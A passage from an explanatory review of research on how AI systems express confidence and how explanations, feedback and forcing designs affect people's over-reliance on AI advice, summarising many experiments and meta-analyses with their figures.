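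**Agreement across samples.** The designer can calculate a confidence level by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the answers match. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence is 70%. Some versions group answers by meaning, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the confidence is still 100%.

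These methods can give quite different results. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The three methods use token probabilities, agreement across samples, and hidden states, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The table gives each method's average for QwQ-32B, an older model with downloadable weights, on legal questions and on a much harder set of expert questions.

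| | Legal questions | Hard expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 82% | 11% |
| Confidence from hidden states | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Confidence from agreement across samples | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Accuracy fell by 71 percentage points, but two of the three confidence scores fell by only 0.11 to 0.13 and the third rose. The scores describe individual steps of reasoning, so they needn't match the share of correct answers. If a chain has 20 independent steps that are each 95% reliable, all of them will be right only about 36% of the time. That is a good reason not to display the average confidence in the steps as the chance that the final answer is right.

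### How well calibrated current models are

Calibration varies widely among recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared how closely the confidence that models from six AI companies stated in their answers, from 0 to 100, matched their accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. At that confidence, it should have made about one error in every 50 answers, but it made about nine. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

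GPT-5.6 Sol also gave almost all its answers a confidence level between 90% and 100%. Subtracting 16 points from each level would correct the average but wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check. Both companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

Newer models aren't always better calibrated, according to *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions. Larger models and those that reasoned longer generally did better, but the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Two models scored better than the one human tester, while several did worse than someone would by guessing at random and stating the true odds of being right.

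A fairly accurate model can score worse than random guessing because the test uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better. On questions with four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% gets an average of 0.19. A model that is right 75% of the time but always states 98% gets 0.24, because each wrong answer scores 0.96.

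A model's stated chances of success may still help show which problems it is more likely to solve, even if the percentages are off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it gave at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and state a chance for each. They removed 13 and had the model try to resolve the rest. The stated chances ranked the conjectures better than random ordering would but far from perfectly, with an AUC of 0.714 (0.5 is random and 1 is perfect).

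A mathematician could use that ranking to decide what the model should try first. But someone who wants to compare the model's confidence with their own needs the percentages to be roughly right.

### Confidence when people and models disagree

A confidence level matters most when a person and an AI disagree, but it can be least reliable in those cases. Suppose the AI in Ben's example from the first section, which is right 80% of the time, reports 80% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is right in only 10 of the 20 cases where Ben disagrees with it, or 50%.

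*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer and then saw suggestions from two AI systems, each with a confidence level and an explanation. When the players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers was about as accurate as choosing at random.

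One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players correctly answered nitrogen. One AI suggested carbon with 93% confidence, and the other suggested nitrogen with 87%. The players kept their answer, but would have lost the points if they had followed the more confident AI.

Overall, the teams did better with AI than either the players or the AI systems did alone. They missed correct suggestions more often than they accepted wrong ones, especially when one of the AI systems repeated the team's own wrong answer. In those cases they missed a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it may be partly reasonable, since an AI system's agreement is some evidence that the team is right.

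The AI systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind current ones. The organizers also asked for questions that would be difficult for both people and AI, so confidence may be a better guide on ordinary questions.

### Doubt expressed in words

Most people who use a chatbot never see a percentage, so they judge its confidence from what it writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Readers tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were, and more so when the explanations were longer. When the researchers matched the style of the explanations to the models' confidence, readers got better at judging accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

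Whether a warning is written in the first person can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues, summarizing an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, report that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when it wrote "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." had less effect, though it gives the same information about how likely the answer is to be right.

Designers can't count on a model's wording to match its confidence. Gani and colleagues had another AI model rate how decisive each step of a reasoning model's text sounded, after checking that its ratings agreed well with people's. The ratings often didn't match their three measures of the reasoning model's confidence, and training a model to reason didn't by itself fix this. Instructions that had helped ordinary models express doubt more accurately mostly failed with reasoning models.

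### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A chatbot's answer can contain several claims, some much more certain than others. A single percentage doesn't show these differences, so Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail would help. They gave 192 people eight medical questions, each with an answer written by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and four of the answers were right. Before deciding, people could open the links in the answer or search the web.

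One group saw no uncertainty, and each of the other groups saw one of these displays:

- **Words:** red shading marked the uncertain words, based on token probabilities.
- **Steps:** a diagram showed the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty percentage that came from asking the model.
- **Whole answer:** a bar showed one uncertainty percentage, also from asking the model.

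| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 65% |
| Steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |

Marking words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, a significant increase. The increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong, so the shading didn't seem to help people tell the difference. One possible reason is that a few red words make the rest of the answer look safe. Some participants said the shading showed them what to check, but opinions were more divided on it than on the other displays.

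Marking steps reduced outside checking but didn't change agreement. People who saw marked steps opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25), though we might expect lower confidence to make people check more.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. That would be a poor substitute for checking other sources, because the percentages came from the same model as the answer. If the model has learned something false, its stated uncertainty may still be low, while a reliable medical website could reveal the mistake.

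None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The questions were hard, and models like GPT-4o mini are often overconfident, so better uncertainty estimates might have helped more. The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences between groups, because the displays and the methods of estimating uncertainty also differed. Only the diagram included arguments for and against the answer, so people may have stopped checking because of the arguments rather than the percentages.

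## What an explanation does

Villavicencio and colleagues tested a diagram that gave arguments for and against a chatbot's answer. People who saw it did less checking of their own. Researchers have two main accounts of how explanations affect people.

In one account, which Buçinca and colleagues use to explain over-reliance, people take the AI's ability to give reasons as a sign of competence and accept its answer without examining those reasons. If this is right, explanations should make people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, almost regardless of what the explanations contain.

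In the other account, people use an explanation to check an answer. Someone who doubts the answer can look for a mistake in the reasons instead of solving the whole problem. This helps only if checking the reasons takes less effort than doing the task, and if the reasons for a wrong answer look wrong. An explanation that meets both conditions should make people accept fewer wrong answers, and one that is hard to follow should change very little.

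### Highlighted words and written arguments

For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people and analyzed about 100 in each condition. Participants classified 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

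Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. With the beer reviews, people were right 88% of the time when the AI explained its answer, about the same as when it showed only its confidence. But in both the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations improved people's answers when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong, as the sign-of-competence account predicts.

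These explanations were poorly suited to checking the AI's answers, though. In the reviews, the software highlighted the words that counted most toward its answer. If a beer review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI wrongly calls it positive, the highlighted praise seems to support that answer. A reader can catch the error only by reading on to the complaint, and the highlight may lead them to stop early. For the law questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for each possible answer, so even a wrong suggestion came with a reasonable-sounding case.

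In the book reviews, explanations improved participants' accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could correct the AI's mistakes in this task without help, and they learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants became harder to persuade after seeing the AI make obvious mistakes.

The researchers also tried highlighting the words that counted against the AI's answer, along with those that supported it, when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with these doubtful answers less often, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

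### A formula on the screen

The weights in a feature-based explanation usually give a simplified picture of a complicated model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a model so simple that its whole formula fit on the screen. In four experiments, 3,800 people used it to estimate the sale prices of New York City apartments. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

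Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features of the apartment for some participants and eight for others. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so people's estimates could differ only because of how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version without its formula. Everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

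The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model would overvalue. It added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, almost as much as for the floor area of 726 square feet. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who didn't see it. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

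Neither account fits these results well. If people had taken the formula as a sign of competence, they should have followed the model more closely on ordinary apartments too. In the first experiment, people who saw the formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it more closely. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence. If people had used the formula to check the model, those who saw it should have caught the overvalued apartment more often.

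Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula then did no harm. In the fourth, people saw the prediction first and the harm returned, but it essentially disappeared when a red message warned them about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The message therefore did more than restore their attention. Still, an explanation takes time to read, and people may spend that time on the model instead of the case.

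### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong answers partly because checking isn't worth the effort. A person can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, or engage with the task by checking the answer or working alone. The person weighs, not necessarily consciously, the effort each option takes against how likely it is to produce the right answer.

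An invented example shows how this works. Suppose each right answer pays 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a person who checks its answers ends up right 95% of the time. Accepting everything earns 40 cents per question on average, and checking earns 47.5 cents. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the effort costs the person less than 7.5 cents. More generally, it is worthwhile when

(accuracy with checking − accuracy of the AI) × reward > cost of checking

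Without an explanation, the only way to check an AI's answer may be to do the whole task. If that takes 20 cents' worth of effort, a sensible person accepts the answer. An explanation that reduces the effort of checking to 5 cents' worth makes checking worthwhile, so over-reliance falls. One that reduces it to 15 cents' worth changes nothing. An explanation also changes nothing if the whole task takes only 2 cents' worth of effort, because people will check anyway. If a right answer pays only one cent, checking gains 0.15 cents, which is hardly worth any effort.

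The model can thus account for earlier experiments in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance. Judging a review is easy without help. Following a written argument about a law question takes about as much effort as answering it. In the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, working from a list of ingredients was probably not much easier than working from the photograph. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpreted these earlier studies after the fact, without measuring anyone's effort in them, but they also tested the model in five new studies.

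Altogether, 731 people tried to find the true exit of a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one and was right about 80% of the time. The explanation was usually a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the path to see whether it crossed one.

| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
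|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions | 340, half of them from the first study | Over-reliance was lower with the path in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the explanation made an error | 286, all but 31 from the first two studies | Over-reliance was lowest when the path changed color after crossing a wall |
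| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | 114 | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| What people would give up to get an explanation | 76 | People gave up more for a path than for written directions, and more in medium mazes than in small ones |

The written directions described the same path as the highlighting, but as lists such as "left, up, right" that people had to trace through the maze themselves, which took much more effort. People who got them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who got no explanation. This is evidence against the sign-of-competence account, since even a hard-to-read explanation should have made the AI more convincing. The evidence is fairly weak because the comparison wasn't planned in advance and a long list of directions may not impress anyone.

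In the last study, people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and solving it with the suggestion and an explanation, for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which a person had no preference between the two options. On average, people would give up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions. They seem to have recognized which explanations saved them effort.

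Nobody accepted a wrong exit when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, but only 15 people saw this version, and each saw about three wrong suggestions. The result also has little bearing on practical design, because software that can tell where a path crosses a wall could reject the answer itself.

A path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because it proves the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit must be right. Most explanations of risk scores offer no such proof. A weight of +0.21 for earlier referrals may describe the model perfectly even when the prediction is badly wrong for a particular family. A caseworker could check whether the referrals really belong to the family, and perhaps notice that the tool has no information about a grandmother who has moved in, but she can't tell from the weights whether the score is right. Vasconcelos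 and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of this kind may not help people judge whether a prediction is correct.

### Lists of features and similar cases

An explanation can also show how the AI did on similar cases. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared this with feature-based explanations. Each of the 26 participants judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what profession an online biography described. They first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with the AI's prediction and thought aloud. Half of the cases came with a feature-based explanation, and the other half with the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, along with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

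The feature-based explanations didn't improve people's decisions, and people over-relied on the AI's wrong predictions. When people saw the similar cases, they over-relied less and did better than either they or the AI did alone.

The recordings suggest why. People rejected a prediction when they had a strong opinion about the answer, when the explanation conflicted with what they knew about the features, or when something made the AI seem unreliable. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, so they ignored the AI's prediction about one. People without a strong opinion checked the explanation for signs of a mistake and tended to accept the prediction if they found none.

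The feature-based explanation colored words in the biographies. One participant described their approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more of the text. Something similar may have happened with the apartment formula. The similar cases appeared separately, so people could read the biography first and form their own view.

The similar cases also contained information that the feature weights didn't. If the AI had misjudged a nearly identical person, the participant could see this and be more careful. The true answers also taught people something about incomes or professions. Copying the answer from the most similar case would have been right only 60% to 63% of the time, so the benefit must have come from more than copying.

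The experiment was small, and each participant saw only three wrong predictions with each kind of explanation. Most participants had worked with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual. The researchers also chose to include more of the AI's errors than would normally occur, so it was right on 62.5% of the cases people saw, compared with 75% to 81% in ordinary testing. This made the AI easier to beat. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wang and Yin in which example-based explanations were worse than feature-based ones at supporting appropriate reliance. The two studies used different kinds of examples, and "example-based" may be too broad a category to predict much.

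### More agreement with a mostly correct AI

A more recent experiment gives separate figures for right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in Germany and Austria judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, an AI model whose advice was right for 75% of the listings. Half of the participants also read the model's explanation.

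Separately, the researchers varied whether people saw only the AI's overall advice or also two partial assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. The table's first two rows compare people with and without explanations, and the last two compare the same 240 people by whether they saw the partial assessments.

| | Accepted correct advice | Overruled wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
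| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Partial assessments as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations significantly raised the acceptance of correct advice and made no detectable difference to how often people overruled wrong advice. Overall accuracy rose from 62% to 65%. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that people became better at telling good advice from bad, because they tested whether explanations affected acceptance differently when the advice was right and when it was wrong, and found no significant difference. The AI was right three times in four, so people could raise their accuracy simply by agreeing with it more often, and would have reached 75% by accepting all of its advice.

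The experiment also can't rule out that explanations made people noticeably worse at catching errors. Each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice. Based on the published interval, people given explanations could plausibly overrule wrong advice about 32% to 44% of the time, compared with 40% for people without them.

The partial assessments had a clearer drawback. People who saw them accepted more correct advice but overruled significantly less wrong advice. The change came from listings where the two assessments agreed. When they disagreed, people behaved much as if they hadn't seen them. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its assessments agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. Agreement still made the advice more convincing, much as the sign-of-competence account would predict. In everyday life, agreement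 between two sources is often a good sign, so people had some reason to be persuaded by it.

### Explanations and evidence

For many factual questions, a person can check an answer against its sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. Participants could use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. Everyone saw how certain the AI was and could open two documents it had based its verdict on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no written explanation.

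People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation did not significantly change these rates, but it affected how much people read. Of those without a written explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. People with explanations still said they used the documents more often than the explanation, in about 68% of their decisions compared with about 60%.

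A written explanation therefore seems to have replaced some reading of the documents without making people more likely to use a wrong verdict. Warren and colleagues suggest that the documents kept people from being misled by explanations. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because everyone had access to the documents. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations more and the documents less, though these correlations were small.

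The documents were one click away in the same window, which probably explains why so many people read them. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. Under the cost-benefit model, checking took less effort because the evidence was next to the verdict.

Evidence can also convince people for poor reasons. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so some participants tried to judge a document's reliability by its style. Several took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A number in a document may thus suggest competence in the same way an explanation does.

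### What the experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Many experiments had several conditions, so the analysis covers 370 effects.

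The researchers divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, so that they could compare prices, diagnoses and reviews on one scale. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (0.07 to 0.39). An organization interested only in the outcomes these experiments measured would usually have done better to let the more accurate of the two decide alone.

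The result of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. People got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. They classified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong.

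Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the results, and they suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. That may go too far, because the analysis compared experiments that had explanations with other experiments that didn't, and these could differ in many other ways. The effects also varied far more than chance would explain, so an average close to zero could include explanations that helped a lot and others that did harm.

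*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) made the more direct comparison, in a meta-analysis of studies where some people got an AI's predictions with explanations and others got only the predictions. The studies had 7,706 participants in all. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). For the people judging used cars, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, an effect of this size would be about one point.

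Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag found no significant difference between explanations based on features, similar cases, or what would have changed the AI's prediction. However, some of the people without explanations saw the AI's confidence, which may have made the benefit of explanations look smaller.

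### Learning from outcomes

Most of these experiments never told participants whether they had been right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the lack of feedback explains much of the disappointing record. They examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and recorded which conditions gave outcome feedback, meaning that people learned the correct answer after each case. A typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback.

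Someone who gets feedback can learn how useful an explanation is. For example, a caseworker might discover that scores based mostly on very old referrals tend to be too high. Without feedback, she has to guess which explanations are good, and a fluent or detailed explanation may seem better than it is.

| Studies with explanations | Effects | Combination compared with the better of human or AI | 95% interval |
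|---|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

People working with an AI tended to do better than either people or the AI alone when they had both explanations and feedback, but worse when they had explanations without feedback. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

This would be an important finding if it held up, but the evidence is thin. Participants got feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers, and the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero. The estimated difference between the two rows is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. None of the papers gave feedback to only some participants, so the analysis compares different experiments with different tasks, people and AI systems. Berger and colleagues checked whether other features of the studies could explain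 the pattern, and its direction stayed the same, but with so few papers that gave feedback, such checks can't rule out much. They call the results "by no means definitive".

The figures also compare people who have an AI with the better of the person and the AI alone, so they don't show that the explanations caused the gain. In the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people got feedback after every review and did better with the AI than either did alone, but adding explanations to the AI's confidence didn't improve their results. With the beer reviews, explanations made people worse at catching the AI's errors despite the feedback. Feedback may be necessary for explanations to help, but it isn't always enough.

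Feedback on ordinary cases may also teach people little about rare ones. In the first apartment experiment, participants learned the true prices of ten apartments in a practice round. They could see that the formula usually worked, but this gave them no warning about an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

In three studies with records of individual decisions, Berger and colleagues also found that people learned over time to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were, but only when they had informative signals. They note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, and many workplaces provide only that kind. A caseworker using the Colorado tool might wait two years to find out whether a low score was right. By then, her own decision to investigate the family may have changed the outcome.

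## Ways of making people think before they accept an answer

A caseworker may wait two years to learn whether a score was right, so designers have also looked for ways to make people think harder when they decide. One approach keeps the AI's recommendation but adds a step before people can accept it. They may have to give their own answer first, wait, ask for the advice, or fill in part of an explanation. Another approach leaves out the recommendation and gives people information to help them reach their own answer.

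Adding a step before people can accept an AI's answer should help if they could spot the AI's errors but don't check. Leaving out the recommendation should help if seeing an answer stops people from working through the problem. Neither will help much if people think hard and still can't tell that the AI is wrong.

### Answering first

One design in the 2021 meal experiment asked people to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, which made them less likely to follow a wrong one. The same approach didn't work in a later experiment, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024). The researchers analyzed data from 628 people in the United States, who chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and not very active, and wants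 to build muscle and become more flexible. A simulated AI suggested an exercise and was right about 71% of the time.

One group chose an exercise before seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI then explained why its suggestion was better than their choice. When the AI was wrong, this group's final answers matched its suggestion 59% of the time, compared with 58% for people who saw the suggestion and an ordinary explanation from the start. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation that addresses a person's own answer is more persuasive, which would cancel the benefit of answering first. This group also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw a comparison between two exercises before they answered.

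*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes a gentler way to make investors think first. One AI tool recommended a set of funds. Another asked people to write down their own plan and reasons, then commented on what they might have missed. People who wrote a plan first had slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades.

Participants were evenly split on which tool they preferred. The tool that recommended funds gave them more new ideas, and some people found it hard to use comments that conflicted with a plan they had already chosen. Zhang and Reicherts suggest that the best time to offer help may be when someone has a rough idea but is still weighing it up. Earlier help can act as an anchor, and later help may not change anything.

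### Leaving part of the explanation out

A partial explanation gives some of the AI's reasoning and leaves the person to work out the rest, in the hope that they will engage with the reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in two studies. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

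People with partial explanations accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people with no explanation, but full explanations worked even better. If the effort of filling in the gaps were what protected people, partial explanations should have worked better than full ones. The result fits the cost-benefit account by Vasconcelos and colleagues better, because in both tasks a full explanation probably made the suggestion easier to check, and leaving part of it out made checking somewhat harder.

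### Asking questions about a plan

AI systems now often write a plan before they carry out a task, which gives people a chance to catch misunderstandings early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help people catch them. They gave 214 people in the UK and the US five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or summarizing a news article. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one left out an important step, and one included irrelevant steps.

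Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any questions their group received, rated it again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers counted it as over-reliance if someone accepted work that contained an error. There were four groups:

- **Assumptions:** participants picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
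- **What if:** participants picked the most important step and said what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both:** participants answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- **No questions:** participants clicked a button marked "Proceed".

Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The experiment supports choosing the assumptions question over the what-if question, but gives only weak evidence that the assumptions question is better than asking no question.

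Participants didn't recognize which design worked best. They rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, significantly above either question alone, even though it didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. They also found it more mentally demanding than the assumptions question. In separate interviews, 12 people tried each question on its own but not the combination. Six preferred the assumptions question, and four preferred the what-if question.

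A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the main result. The estimated odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the group without questions. It also shows people as more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, although the raw figures show they were less accurate. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis mistakenly used inaccurate feedback as the outcome. This is only a guess, but it fits Ghosh and colleagues' description of the two analyses as consistent.

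The questions differed in how specific they were to the plan, as well as in the kind of thinking they called for. GPT-4o wrote the possible assumptions separately for each step of each plan, while the what-if question used the same template every time. The list may have helped people by giving them specific information about the plan.

### What an interruption does by itself

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman raised a broader doubt about forcing studies in a 2022 post on a statistics blog. Her first reaction to them is disappointment that all you have to do is interrupt people, because if a pause is enough to fix their decisions, they can't have been thinking very carefully. She expects the harder problems to be those in which people reason deliberately but from mistaken beliefs.

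She still sees a use for the studies. Researchers could use an interruption as a baseline for more elaborate designs, because it shows how much people improve just by paying attention. Without that baseline, they may credit a new explanation with an improvement that any interruption would have produced.

The writing experiment comes close to such a comparison. The what-if question and the assumptions question both interrupted people and sent them back to the plan, but people over-relied more with the what-if question. Interruption alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups. The results for partial explanations are harder to interpret because people who received no explanation were not interrupted. A stronger test would have given that group a pause of the same length.

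### Long experiments and complacency

People may also accept wrong answers because the experiment is tedious. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues point out that participants often judge 20 to 50 cases in a row, while many people don't use AI this way at work. If the long series makes participants careless, these studies exaggerate how much people over-rely on AI outside experiments.

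To test this, the researchers had 47 people read 50 short biographies and pick each subject's profession from five options, with an AI's prediction on the screen. They divided the biographies into ten blocks of five and put one wrong prediction in each block, so they could track over-reliance over time. Some participants did all 50 in one session. The others did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. In each group, some people saw an explanation that highlighted words in the biography.

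Among people who did everything in one session, the fitted trend in over-reliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. They were also putting in less effort by the end, with the time they spent on each biography falling from about 24 seconds to 10.

Short sessions didn't reliably prevent over-reliance from increasing. It rose from about 58% to 71% among people who were given explanations, but fell slightly, from about 56% to 51%, among those who weren't. Each group had only about 12 people, so a few careless answers could change the trend. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, which suggests that splitting up the work didn't make it less tiresome.

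Zhang and Reicherts later cite this experiment as evidence that over-reliance grows even when people use an AI only briefly at a time, but it grew only among people who saw explanations. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open. People may get tired, or they may come to trust any AI that is usually right. If growing trust is the cause, over-reliance will also grow at work, where people may use the same tool for years.

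People can also get used to the interruptions in forcing designs, and short studies may miss this. The writing sessions lasted about an hour, and experiments like the exercise study typically take about 15 minutes. A caseworker who has answered the same question about every family for six months may no longer give it much thought.

### Adding a step only where it should pay

Making people think before they accept an answer takes time and can lead them to reject good advice. Adaptive systems try to reduce both problems by doing this only when the AI is likely to be wrong or the person is likely to benefit.

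Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases and people normally accept all its answers. A 30-second pause leads them to correct 40% of the wrong answers but to replace 10% of the right answers with wrong ones. The AI is right in 15 of the 30 cases where it reports low confidence and in 65 of the 70 where it reports high confidence.

| Where people pause | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Change in correct decisions | Time spent |
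|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cases | 8 | 8 | 0 | 50 minutes |
| The 30 low-confidence cases | 6 | 1.5 | +4.5 | 15 minutes |
| The 70 high-confidence cases | 2 | 6.5 | −4.5 | 35 minutes |

Pausing only when the AI has low confidence takes 15 minutes and produces four or five more correct decisions, whereas pausing on every case takes 50 minutes and doesn't improve decisions. But pausing selectively works only if the AI is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low.

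Designers could write such a rule by hand or have software learn one from records of past decisions. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of their 2026 paper on adaptive support. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that earn a high reward. "Offline" means that the software learns from existing records instead of by experimenting on people.

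The researchers first had 142 people choose between two sets of exercises for fictional characters. For each question, the system gave one of four kinds of help:

- no help at all
- a recommendation with an explanation
- an explanation alone
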